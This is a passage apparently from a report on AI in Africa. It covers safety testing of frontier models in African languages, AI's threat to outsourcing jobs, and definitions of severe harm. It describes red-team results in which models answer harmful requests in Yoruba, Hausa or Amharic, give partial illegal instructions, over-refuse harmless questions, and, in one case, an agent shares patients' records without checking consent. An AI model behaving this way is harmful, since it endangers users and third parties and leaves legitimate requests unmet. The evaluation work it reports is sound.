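Some remedies would help with both present harms and existential risk. Compulsory incident reports, access for outside testers and protection for whistleblowers would help against biased loan decisions as well as deceptive AI agents. The labellers in Nairobi were also doing safety work, because their labels trained OpenAI's filter to recognise what to block, and exhausted people paid $2 an hour may do that work badly. Other remedies help with only one, so governments still have to decide where to put additional effort. Securing a model's weights against theft, for example, does not raise moderators' pay, and banning face recognition does not stop anyone from using AI to make a pathogen.

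Several African authors accept the evidence on present harms and want work on catastrophic risk too. Orembo calls concerns about frontier models legitimate and proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few countries could staff their own. Samuel Segun, the lead author of the Cape Town agenda on AI safety, also wants an African institute, along with rules based on human rights, according to the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025). Even Adams, a prominent critic of existential-risk talk, now works under the heading of safety, and joined Segun and two other colleagues for a September 2025 webinar described in Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025). Cecil Abungu and his co-authors at Brookings argue more directly for African capacity against severe harms. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*,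 by a practitioner with a role at the International Telecommunication Union, asks that "AI governance" in international forums cover catastrophic risk as well as economic regulation. It treats catastrophic risk as a subject for Africans too, and argues that they have too little part in the work on it.

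## Are frontier models less safe in African languages?

Most AI models are less safe in African languages than in English, though in the best recent models the difference has become small. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, gave useful answers to about half of their harmful requests in Zulu but to fewer than 1% of the same requests in English. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel concluded that models still perform far worse in many languages, including African ones, and can be less safe in them. In its brief on capacity-building, the panel also stresses the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

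### Why safety training may not carry over

Hausa speakers are at a disadvantage at every stage of a model's development. There is little digital text in Hausa, so a model is trained on few examples of how Hausa speakers phrase a threat, an insult or a symptom, and it interprets them less reliably.

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces. Common English words usually stay whole, but words in other languages often break into fragments that mean little by themselves. The problem is especially bad for Amharic, which has its own script. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect that this fragmentation is why the models they tested misunderstood Amharic more often than Hausa, although developers have roughly comparable resources for the two languages.

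Developers then give the model safety training, mostly in English. They show it harmful requests with suitable refusals, and people score its answers. This training carries over to Hausa only if the model connects a Hausa request with the English ones it was trained to refuse. A model with no Hausa is fairly harmless because it can't answer, and one with good Hausa will probably identify the request as harmful. The riskiest model is likely to be one with enough Hausa to answer the request but not enough to identify it as harmful.

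Many companies add a content filter, a separate and usually smaller model that checks users' requests and the main model's replies. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested several filters in ten African languages, with about 1,000 prompts in each, half of them harmful. Nearly half of the filters scored 53% or less on a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, and on which guessing would score about 50%. Some filters, including Meta's Llama Guard, mostly missed harmful requests, while others mostly flagged harmless ones. The large companies' general-purpose models usually did much better at the same task.

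### What the rates measure

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The harmful-response rate is the share that it answers in a way that serves the harmful purpose. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines.

A model can also give a useless answer, such as by repeating the question. Suppose it receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, complies with 10 and gives useless answers to the other 30. Its refusal rate is 60% and its harmful-response rate is 10%. Some researchers exclude refused requests when they calculate the harmful-response rate, which would make it 25%. All the harmful-response rates below are shares of all requests.

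A model can look safe in a language it can barely write. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, one model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful prompts before any extra training, mainly because it could hardly produce Hausa. An AI judge rated 96% of these refusals as low quality, and the model was unhelpful on 74% of harmless prompts.

### Results for individual models

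Akinode and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of recent models. They machine-translated 100 harmful requests from an established English test into seven African languages, and human translators corrected the translations. The table gives the harmful-response rates in per cent. The average also includes Igbo, Chichewa and isiXhosa.

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Yoruba | Average of seven African languages |
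|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 8 | 22 | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 34 | 8 | 58 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 16 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 30 | 19 |

Each percentage point is a single request, so the difference between Sonnet and Opus in Yoruba is too small to be meaningful. The difference between 2% and 58% for Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, is far too large to be chance. Swahili, which has the most digital text of the seven languages, is among the safest for most models, and Yoruba is usually among the least safe.

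The gap in harmful answers looks smaller in a larger set of 543 requests per language, which also covers African places and institutions. Across sixteen models, the average harmful-response rate was 16% in English and 17% in African languages. Refusals fell from 78% to 63%, and off-target answers rose from 6% to 20%. On this evidence, switching to an African language makes models give off-target answers much more often than it makes them give harmful ones. However, most of the additional requests had passed a filter that removed requests GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the harmful-response rates, even in English, are higher than they would be for a random selection.

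In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin to six mostly older models. Native speakers, rather than an AI judge, scored 120 answers per model in each language. GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of the English prompts but only 1% of the Yoruba ones, and its harmful-response rate rose from 18% to 41%. The raters judged that it understood 72% of the Yoruba prompts, which fits the idea that models are most dangerous in languages they only partly understand. Qwen3 32B understood 8% of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful answers to only 1%. In Pidgin, which is closer to English, it understood 87% and gave harmful answers to 28%, about twice its English rate.

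The raters' scores for understanding are doubtful, though. They credited GPT-4o Mini with understanding only half of the English prompts, probably because they counted many short refusals as failures to understand. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception among the six models. Its harmful-response rate was 13% in English, 12% in Pidgin and 6% in Yoruba, and the raters credited it with understanding at least 92% of the prompts in each language.

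### The joint tests with Kenya

Kenya has taken part in two multilingual tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports on the first, which covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 74% of the other's. The results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result.

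The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili, depending on the kind of harm. For a Kenyan agency choosing between them, the choice of model would therefore have affected users' safety more than the choice to offer the service in Swahili instead of English. The Kenyan team also saw models answer Swahili questions in English, or give part of the instructions for something before warning that it was illegal.

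The later test, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents 156 simulated tasks per language involving fraud or private information. In Swahili, one model handled 51% of the tasks safely and the other 20%. Their averages across all nine languages were 46% and 23%, so Swahili was not unusual. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not finish it, so a failure did not necessarily mean harm. But some failures were serious, such as when the better model agreed to share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had consented.

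Kenyan researchers wrote ten of the fraud tasks, translated the material into Swahili and judged the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running the models itself in either exercise. Kenya might therefore struggle to repeat the test when a new model comes out, which is when a regulator would most want the results.

### Is the gap closing?

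The safety gap between English and African languages has narrowed in the best models. On the translated requests, English and the African average differed by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and by about 2 points for GPT-5.2, released at the end of 2025. Azime and colleagues found a similarly small gap in GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 97 out of 100 for handling risk in African languages and 99 in English. However, the judge was another OpenAI model and may have scored Luna too generously.

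The same judge gave Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, 69 in African languages and 88 in English. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is older and small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 32 and 76. These are the kinds of models that many African developers can afford. A health ministry that chooses such a model for digital sovereignty may have weaker protection in its citizens' languages unless it pays for further training.

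None of these studies includes the flagship models of late 2026. OpenAI has published some results in African languages in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The GPT-4o card covered Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, and the GPT-5 card covered Swahili and Yoruba. But these tests measured how well the models answered questions, not whether they refused dangerous ones.

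A model can give more harmful answers in a language as it comes to understand that language better. Grok 3 gave harmful answers to 13% of locally written Amharic requests and off-target answers to 50%. With its successor, Grok 4.3, off-target answers fell to 27%, but harmful answers rose to 18%. Grok 4.3 had apparently learned more Amharic without learning to refuse often enough in it.

### Bad advice to ordinary users

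Most of these tests imitate someone who wants to do harm. Far more people ask chatbots about everyday problems such as a fever or a tax bill, and a wrong answer can hurt them. In the first joint test, testers asked a model in Swahili what to do after someone has hacked your online tax account. The model explained how to view the account's transactions. This would not count as a failure of safety training, but it didn't help the taxpayer secure the account.

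There is much less evidence on this second kind of failure, and none of these studies tested health advice systematically. Scores for writing quality provide some indirect evidence. Azime and colleagues' judge scored Gemini 3.6 Flash's language at 93 in English and 69 in African languages. The model's scores for handling risk were much closer, at 88 and 83. A model could therefore be nearly as good at recognising a dangerous request in Hausa or Wolof as in English, but much worse at explaining how to give a child medicine.

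Small differences add up when many people use the same system. Suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of its English answers and 1.5% of its Hausa answers. These rates are invented, but the gap of one percentage point is small compared with most of those above. Over a million questions in each language, English speakers would get 5,000 dangerous answers and Hausa speakers 15,000. If one in fifty of these answers led to an injury, the Hausa answers would lead to 200 more injuries than the English ones.

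A typical test would miss this gap. With 100 questions in each language, testers would expect 0.5 dangerous answers in English and 1.5 in Hausa, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, they would need about 1,550 questions per language, and people who know both Hausa and medicine to check the Hausa answers.

This doesn't mean the ministry should withdraw the chatbot. For a mother in a village without a nurse, the alternative may be no advice at all, and a system that is wrong 1.5% of the time could still help many more people than it hurts. Over-refusal can also harm her, if the chatbot mistakes her question about a dose for a harmful request and declines to answer. But she cannot tell which answers are dangerous, so the ministry has to find out before it offers her the service.

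### How good the tests are

Researchers or an AI model wrote most of the prompts in English. The researchers then translated them by machine and had native speakers correct the translations. An accurate translation can still be a request that no Nigerian would make. Prompts adapted to African settings produced harmful answers more often than plain translations did. For GPT-5.2, the average rate across English and the seven African languages rose from 3% to 11%. The rate in English also rose, from 1% to 7%, so part of the increase is unrelated to language. Still, tests that only translate foreign prompts probably make models look safer than they are.

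Human raters are scarce. Anyanwu and colleagues had two per language, and many other researchers use an AI judge to save money. Akinode and colleagues' main AI judge agreed with the majority view of three native speakers on 80% of answers in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic, so the Amharic figures in the table above are much less certain than the Swahili ones. In the joint test of agents, the AI judges disagreed with the Kenyan raters on about 40% of the Swahili tasks.

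Many Africans also switch between languages within a sentence (code-switching), which most tests don't cover. Akinode and colleagues tested mixed-language requests and found that models misunderstood fewer of them than requests entirely in an African language. Harmful answers became more common in some cases and less common in others. A company whose customers mix Yoruba and English therefore can't infer how safe a model is for them from separate tests in each language.

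### Language data as a condition of safety

African governments pay for language data mainly so that more people can use AI, but developers and testers need the same data to make models safe. Azime and colleagues used their prompts, together with a larger AI-generated set, to train a content filter that performs about as well as some filters up to thirty times its size and is small enough for organisations with little computing power to run. They also retrained a small open-weight model, Tiny Aya Earth, on suitable answers to harmful and harmless requests. Its score for telling the two kinds of request apart in African languages rose from 76% to 87%, though retraining did not work equally well on every model. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in poorer countries, partly funded the work, so at least one funder of language data already supports safety work.

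Without such data, nobody can find out how unsafe a model is. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) ranks languages as candidates for safety tests by how much web text they have, how well Google's Gemini translates them, how many people speak them and whether their countries have an AI policy. It puts languages missing from a standard translation dataset, such as Tigre, in the group that needs basic support first. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues call for tests in at least 25 African languages as part of an early-warning system. That is far more than the seven or ten in today's studies, but still a small share of the continent's two thousand.

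Grok's results in Amharic are a reason to do more than collect data. If a government pays for thousands of hours of recorded speech and developers use them only to make models more fluent, the models' harmful answers may become more fluent too. Some of the money should therefore go to native speakers who write refusals, check filters and test the finished model. This would add little to the cost of a project that already employs people to record and transcribe their language.

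A model that is less safe in Yoruba also puts people outside Africa at risk, because criminals anywhere can use it. These tests mostly cover fraud, hacking, harassment and similar harms, so they are weak evidence about biological weapons, against which some developers have added special safeguards. A model's help is also less useful in a language it writes badly, but that protection will fade as its Yoruba improves. A developer outside Africa that fears catastrophic misuse therefore has its own reason to pay for safety testing in Yoruba, even if few of its customers speak the language.

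## Could advanced AI close the path to growth through services and outsourcing?

Advanced AI could close much of this path to growth, although African outsourcing was still growing at the end of 2026. A model that is safe in Yoruba or Swahili can still hurt African economies by providing a cheaper way to do work that Africans had hoped to sell.

### Why governments count on services

For about half a century, poor countries could grow fairly reliably by moving farm workers into factories and exporting what they made. This works less well now because factories need fewer workers for the same output, and new African factories have to compete with large, efficient Asian manufacturers. In many countries, factory employment now peaks at a much lower income than it did in Europe, a pattern the economist Dani Rodrik calls premature deindustrialisation.

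Several African governments therefore hope to export services instead, especially through business process outsourcing, in which firms hire companies elsewhere for work such as call centres, data entry and accounting. Their model is India. *Preparing for AI in the BPO and ITES Sector in Africa* (Scott, Natabaalo and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firms Caribou and Genesis Analytics, reports that India's outsourcing and IT services industry earned nearly $200 billion in 2021, about 8% of GDP, and employed five million people. All of Africa has 1.1 million such jobs and 2% of the world market. In 2022 the industry brought in $5.2 billion in South Africa, $4.3 billion in Egypt, $2.9 billion in Morocco, $567 million in Kenya, $139 million in Ghana and $87 million in Rwanda.

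These sums are still small, about 0.5% of GDP in Kenya, and they depend on which services are counted. KBC's *40pc of tasks in Africa’s growing tech outsourcing sector may be affected* puts Kenya's market at only $272 million in 2025, probably because it leaves out most IT services.

The governments' targets are much larger. Kenya wants a million outsourcing jobs within five years, nearly as many as the whole continent has today. Uganda wants 100,000, and South Africa's 2021 plan aimed for up to 500,000 by 2030. Scott and colleagues expected 1.8 million more jobs across Africa by 2030, based on trends in early 2025. By a common estimate, 10 to 12 million young Africans start looking for work every year, so outsourcing would not have employed most of them anyway. But it earns foreign currency, often pays far more than the minimum wage, and employs people with little experience. Young people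 took about 90% of South Africa's new offshore jobs in 2025 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Business services job opportunities on the rise*).

### How AI undercuts low wages

A British bank hires agents in Cape Town largely because they cost less than agents in Leeds. If an AI system can answer the bank's customers for less than the cheapest worker anywhere, lower wages in Cape Town no longer give the bank a reason to hire there. The bank can then run its customer service from Britain with AI and a small team.

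AI will probably automate routine tasks first, and new workers and firms learn the business by doing those tasks. A Ghanaian company that has never answered simple questions about parcels will find it harder to win a contract to manage insurance claims.

The money that the bank used to pay agents in Cape Town, who spent it in local shops and paid local taxes, also goes instead to an AI company in California and its chip supplier. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warned of this before ChatGPT existed, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. They argue that AI tends to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which are what most poor countries have to sell, and to favour a few "superstar" firms in powerful countries.

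A simple model of a resource exporter shows how a whole country can lose from an invention. World output is Y = L^γ × N^(1−γ), where L is skilled labour in rich countries and N is the natural resource. In competitive markets, the exporter receives a share 1−γ of world output. Suppose an invention raises output from 100 to 110 but cuts the exporter's share from 30% to 20%. The exporter's income falls from 30 to 22, even though the world is richer. The same arithmetic applies if N stands for the labour of call-centre agents.

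When winners and losers live in the same country, the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this across borders on the necessary scale. They recommend international rules that would let countries tax digital transactions within their own territory. Such rules would help Kenya tax the AI that Kenyans buy, but they would not make up for a lost export contract, because the customer would be in Britain and the AI company in the United States.

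Korinek and Stiglitz also suggested that services and farming could partly replace manufacturing as a source of growth. That advice looks riskier now that AI can do so much office work.

### What a resolved query costs

How soon clients switch depends on prices. Norah, a Ugandan agent whom Scott and colleagues interviewed, had to resolve 20 queries a shift until her employer introduced an AI assistant that suggests four replies to each query, and raised the target to 30. In a hypothetical contract with the same targets, a company pays an African call centre $30 per shift to answer its customers' written queries. The $30 covers wages, supervision, office space and profit, and the assistant adds $0.10 per query.

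South African labour costs more. Mzekandaba (2026), in *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*, reports that the country added 26,346 offshore jobs in 2025 and earned $422 million in export revenue. This revenue is probably from the new jobs alone, since it would hardly pay the wages of the whole offshore workforce. On that basis, revenue is about $16,000 per job, or $70 a shift if an agent works 230 shifts a year.

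Fin, an AI customer service agent, costs $0.99 for each conversation it resolves, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Salesforce (2026), which bought Fin's maker in September, says Fin resolves 76% of queries on average. This example assumes that people handle the rest with the assistant's help, and that these harder queries take twice as long as routine ones.

| Arrangement | Cost per query, Uganda | Cost per query, South Africa | Human shifts per 1,000 queries |
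|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | $1.50 | $3.50 | 50 |
| Workers with an AI assistant | $1.10 | $2.43 | 33 |
| AI first, workers for the rest | $1.16 | $1.68 | 13 |
| AI alone, if it could resolve everything | $0.99 | $0.99 | 0 |

In Uganda, paying workers with an assistant to handle the routine queries still costs slightly less than sending those queries to Fin. The client would switch to Fin if its price fell below $0.91. In South Africa the switching price is $1.98, twice what Fin charges, so a client there should switch already. More than half of the remaining human work there would then disappear.

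The hard queries would stay in Africa longer. British or American staff would cost several times as much, so the client would have little reason to bring this work home unless too few queries remained to justify managing a foreign supplier. Africa would lose the whole contract once AI could also resolve the hard queries for less than $1.71 each in Uganda or $3.86 in South Africa.

The example probably makes the AI look better than it is. Fin's maker counts a conversation as resolved if the customer asks for no further help after the last answer, which would include customers who give up. AI prices could also rise. Gartner (2026), a research and consulting firm, predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, because data centres will become more expensive, AI companies will stop subsidising their customers and the queries will get harder. BPESA's *South Africa's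 Best BPO Argument Isn't Cost Anymore*, written by an executive at an outsourcing firm, puts experienced South African agents in the same price range. At $3, AI would be too expensive for the routine queries in either country.

Gartner's forecast is hard to reconcile with developers' continued success in getting the same capability from less compute. Gartner also used to forecast savings, and in 2022 it expected AI to cut call centres' labour costs by $80 billion in 2026. Using AI to handle complicated complaints may well cost $3, but the price of answering a question about a late parcel will more likely fall.

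### Exposed jobs and lost jobs

Economists call a job exposed if AI could do a good part of its tasks. Exposure does not mean anyone has lost the job or will lose it. To measure exposure, Scott and colleagues listed 130 tasks in 36 outsourcing roles and judged how much of each task AI could take over within five years. They found that about 40% of the work was at high risk. The figure was 52% for junior roles and 4% for senior ones, and 68% of the jobs are junior. Women's work was about 10% more exposed than men's, because more women have junior jobs in customer service and support.

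Most other African work is much less exposed. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could affect 26% of jobs in low-income countries, compared with 60% in advanced economies. The International Labour Organization, which used a narrower definition and looked only at generative AI, put the shares at 11% and 34% in 2025. The shares are lower in low-income countries mostly because more people there work as farmers and market traders.

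Whether exposure turns into lost jobs depends partly on how fast demand grows. Scott and colleagues thought that growth would outweigh automation in customer service if AI improved slowly. But their report gives two annual growth rates, 24% in the text and 12% in a chart. If AI takes over 40% of the work within five years, employment still rises by about 75% at the higher rate, because the amount of work nearly triples, but by only 6% at the lower rate. If AI takes over 60%, employment falls by about 30% at the lower rate.

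So far, outsourcing in South Africa is still growing. It added more jobs in 2025 than in any year since 2018. Cape Town alone now has more than 100,000 outsourcing workers, about 70,000 of whom serve foreign customers. Foreign companies are still investing. Atain opened a new centre there in August 2026 and plans to expand from about 1,500 to 2,100 employees. These jobs matter a lot because South Africa's unemployment rate is 33.7%.

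Expectations have nevertheless fallen. *BPO sector unlikely to reach 500 000 jobs target* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that in October the head of the industry association BPESA gave up on the target of 500,000 jobs. South Africa has created about 200,000 since 2006, which is 300,000 short of the target. The association now expects only 150,000 more by 2030, partly because of AI and partly because clients want more complex roles, which are fewer in number. Even that would require about 30,000 new jobs a year, more than in the record year of 2025.

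AI is also changing the work itself by taking over routine calls and leaving South African agents with harder problems that take longer, according to *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026). BPESA concedes in its article that automation took "a lot of offshore volume" but adds that complex work is now coming back to people.

The payments company Klarna is the usual example of a client that went too far in replacing workers with AI. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that in 2025 Klarna's chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again. Klarna kept the AI, however, and its experience is better evidence about the AI of 2024 than about the much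 more capable agents of late 2026.

The growth figures are good evidence that AI has not yet destroyed South Africa's outsourcing industry, but weaker evidence about the next five years. Outsourcing contracts often last several years, so employment can keep rising after AI becomes cheaper than workers. South Africa may also be winning work from more expensive countries while the total shrinks.

### Reasons to expect new work

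AI can also help African workers compete. Scott and colleagues cite a study of customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average. Novices gained 34%, while the most experienced agents gained very little. This should help countries with many beginners, such as Uganda and Rwanda, catch up with the Philippines. But these gains do not guarantee more jobs. After Norah's target rose from 20 queries to 30, her employer needed 50% more queries to keep the same number of agents busy.

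Lower costs may bring in some of that extra work. A small company that could never afford a help desk might pay for one at $1 a query. AI companies also need people to prepare data and check results. Scott and colleagues expect this work to grow by 37% a year, but it accounts for only 3% of African outsourcing jobs, and AI is learning to label data too.

Some Kenyans could work without an outsourcing firm. allAfrica's *Remote Work 2.0* (2026) describes how tools such as ChatGPT and Claude could help them sell software, accounting or design directly to clients abroad. But clients can use the same tools. AI could help a Kenyan designer serve three times as many customers, but she loses out if those customers no longer need a designer.

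Law and habit will protect some jobs, too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice its chatbot gave a passenger. Such decisions make companies more careful about leaving customers alone with AI. Gartner also expects demand for human agents to increase because of new rules on the right to speak to a person.

The low exposure of farming and informal work to AI offers limited reassurance, because most Africans could keep their current work while their countries lose one of the few remaining ways to get richer. A chatbot will not replace a woman selling tomatoes in Kumasi, for example, but her daughter may lose the chance of an office job that pays several times as much.

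### If AI becomes transformative

Scott and colleagues set out four scenarios. If AI stagnates, outsourcing keeps growing. If progress is uneven, accounting suffers and other services do better. If it is fast, Africa loses part of the world market and turns to customers at home and in neighbouring countries. In the last scenario, AI matches people at most mental work and the outsourcing industry in its current form ends. They considered the more extreme scenarios unlikely in the near future.

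That judgement was reasonable in February 2025 but looks much weaker now. The paper said that no single AI system could yet recognise images, make forecasts and produce text, and the leading models of 2026 do all three. AI progress now looks more like the paper's rapid-progress scenario, while South African employment still looks like its stagnation scenario. Employment will probably shift towards the rapid-progress scenario too, because firms usually take years to reorganise around a new tool.

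In the theoretical paper *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo concludes that if AI could do all valuable work, wages would settle at the cost of the compute needed to replace a worker. In the earlier example, an agent who resolves 30 queries a shift could not bring in more than $9 a day if AI resolved the same queries for $0.30 each. Rich countries would face the same ceiling, but their governments could tax the owners of the AI and share out the money, while Kenya has few such owners to tax.

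Poor countries could also gain, because they buy services as well as sell them. Kenyans could get cheap legal advice, engineering and medical expertise that they cannot afford today. A country with almost no service exports, such as Chad, might gain more from these lower prices than it loses. Zambia could sell more copper for data centres and power lines, although Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to save resources. Farming and construction would change more slowly than office work, because robots are expensive and African labour is cheap.

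The results therefore depend on what a country sells and on who controls the AI. If good open-weight models remain available, competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them, and African users would receive most of the benefit. If two or three companies own the only models worth using, they could charge much more. Korinek and Stiglitz also see a political danger. Industrialisation gave workers power by making them valuable, and technology that makes them less necessary could take that power away. This would be especially serious where democratic institutions are already weak.

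### Who is planning for this?

No African government appears to have published a plan for losing its service exports to AI. The African Union's Continental Strategy lists job displacement as a risk but does not analyse what would happen to a country that relied on outsourcing for growth. South Africa's 2021 plan has four scenarios, and all of them assume growth, from 250,000 jobs to 500,000. The African agenda for AI safety by Segun, Adams and colleagues names disruption of outsourcing as a systemic risk, but it is not government policy.

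Kenya has come closest to connecting AI and outsourcing. In July 2026 its Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI and adopted an outsourcing policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*). A month later Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called for preparing workers for displacement (allAfrica, 2026, *'Jobs Will Be Lost'*). His main remedies were talent, skills and digital infrastructure, which are useful in most scenarios. But training 100,000 people to answer simple queries would be a mistake if AI can soon answer them for less.

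A government that puts development first therefore has a reason to follow frontier AI, even if it never worries about pathogens or loss of control. Kenya could collect a few hundred real queries from its call centres, remove the customers' details, and try them on each major new model. Officials would record how many queries the model resolved, how much this cost, and which ones still needed a person. Two or three people could do this, and the results would help ministers decide which skills to teach and whether to offer a call-centre company a ten-year tax break. The same people would learn how to test AI models, a skill Kenya would need for any work on catastrophic risk.

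## What severe harm could frontier AI do in Africa?

Frontier AI could plausibly contribute to a disaster that kills thousands of Africans or destroys a large part of a country's yearly income. No such case is known so far, and the evidence is simulations, historical comparisons and argument. The African researchers who warn of this think the same model can do more damage in a country with few nurses and an unreliable power grid, and that the people who test models rarely take this into account.

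### Where severe harm begins

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) defines a severe AI risk as a material risk that frontier AI will lead to "critical harm". The main threshold for critical harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people over months. Death or grave injury to hundreds within weeks also counts, because people have less time to cope with a sudden shock. The economic threshold is a loss of 5% of a country's annual GDP.

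The casualty thresholds are based on recent African disasters unrelated to frontier AI. In November 2020, attacks in the Ethiopian town of Axum killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours. Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 post-election crisis killed at least 3,000 people in five months. Burundi's 2015 crisis killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year. That seems to be too few deaths over too long a period to meet either threshold, so the definition may exclude one of the cases used to set it.

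The economic threshold is a response to how AI companies define severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues point out that a $200 billion loss would be about 6% of Britain's annual output, but 150% of Kenya's and twelve years of Rwanda's. They conclude that such thresholds hide the economic dangers to most African countries. This is right about purely economic disasters, but a disaster that killed thousands of people in Kigali would still meet OpenAI's definition.

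Companies have changed their definitions since the versions Ireri and colleagues cite. Anthropic used similar numbers in 2023, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives none and lists "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as an example of catastrophic harm. The collapse of one small economy might not qualify. OpenAI now has a second definition for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident as severe harm.

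### A billion dollars in Rwanda, Kenya and the United States

Those lower numbers come from California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition doesn't require the victims to be Californian. New York has since replaced its earlier threshold of 100 people with California's numbers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

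The table compares the billion-dollar threshold with 5% of GDP. The 2025 GDP figures come from the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) 2025* (2026), FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Kenya* and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* for the United States.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | $16 billion | $0.8 billion | 6% |
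| Kenya | $136 billion | $6.8 billion | 0.7% |
| United States | $30.8 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.003% |

The two thresholds are equal for a country with a GDP of $20 billion. In smaller economies, the 5% rule catches losses that California's misses. In larger economies, including Kenya's, California's threshold is lower. The same event can therefore be severe under one definition but not under another, as these invented examples show. The examples assume that frontier AI caused the harm in the way each definition requires.

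| Event | Ireri and colleagues | California | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million of damage in Rwanda | Severe | Below | Below |
| $3 billion of damage in Kenya | Below | Severe | Below |
| $300 billion of damage in the United States | Below | Severe | Severe |
| 80 deaths in one day | Below | Severe | Below |
| 400 deaths in three weeks | Severe | Severe | Below |

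An African government could use whichever threshold is lower. But for the smallest states, 5% of GDP may be too low to single out extreme events. In São Tomé and Príncipe, that is about $40 million, and hackers stole twice as much from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 without using frontier AI.

### From hazard to harm

Ireri and colleagues divide risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure, the same three factors as in the formula that Jecker and colleagues mention.

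Their example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. It used much the same strategy everywhere, mainly spraying, and succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. Malaria was the hazard in every region, but in Africa it affected a very large area, and health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication. The planners had concentrated on the hazard and paid too little attention to the size of the affected area and the weakness of the health systems.

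A severe AI risk must also pass two tests. It passes the amplification test if the harm would have stayed below the threshold without frontier AI. It passes the suddenness test if the harm would arrive fast enough to break with the normal course of events. A thousand deaths spread over ten years would fail the suddenness test, and Ireri and colleagues would treat them as a social effect of AI that calls for different methods. They also admit that a framework built around existing dangers may miss entirely new ones.

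### Why a test may not transfer

Researchers usually test a model on its own, or in a simulated setting with reliable electricity and trained staff. Ireri and colleagues warn of a "framing trap", in which testers examine a model's answers but not the institution that uses them, and a "portability trap", in which testers assume that a system safe in one society is safe in another. Ireri and colleagues cite figures showing that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 needed for universal health coverage. Only about 1% of the world's health data comes from Africa.

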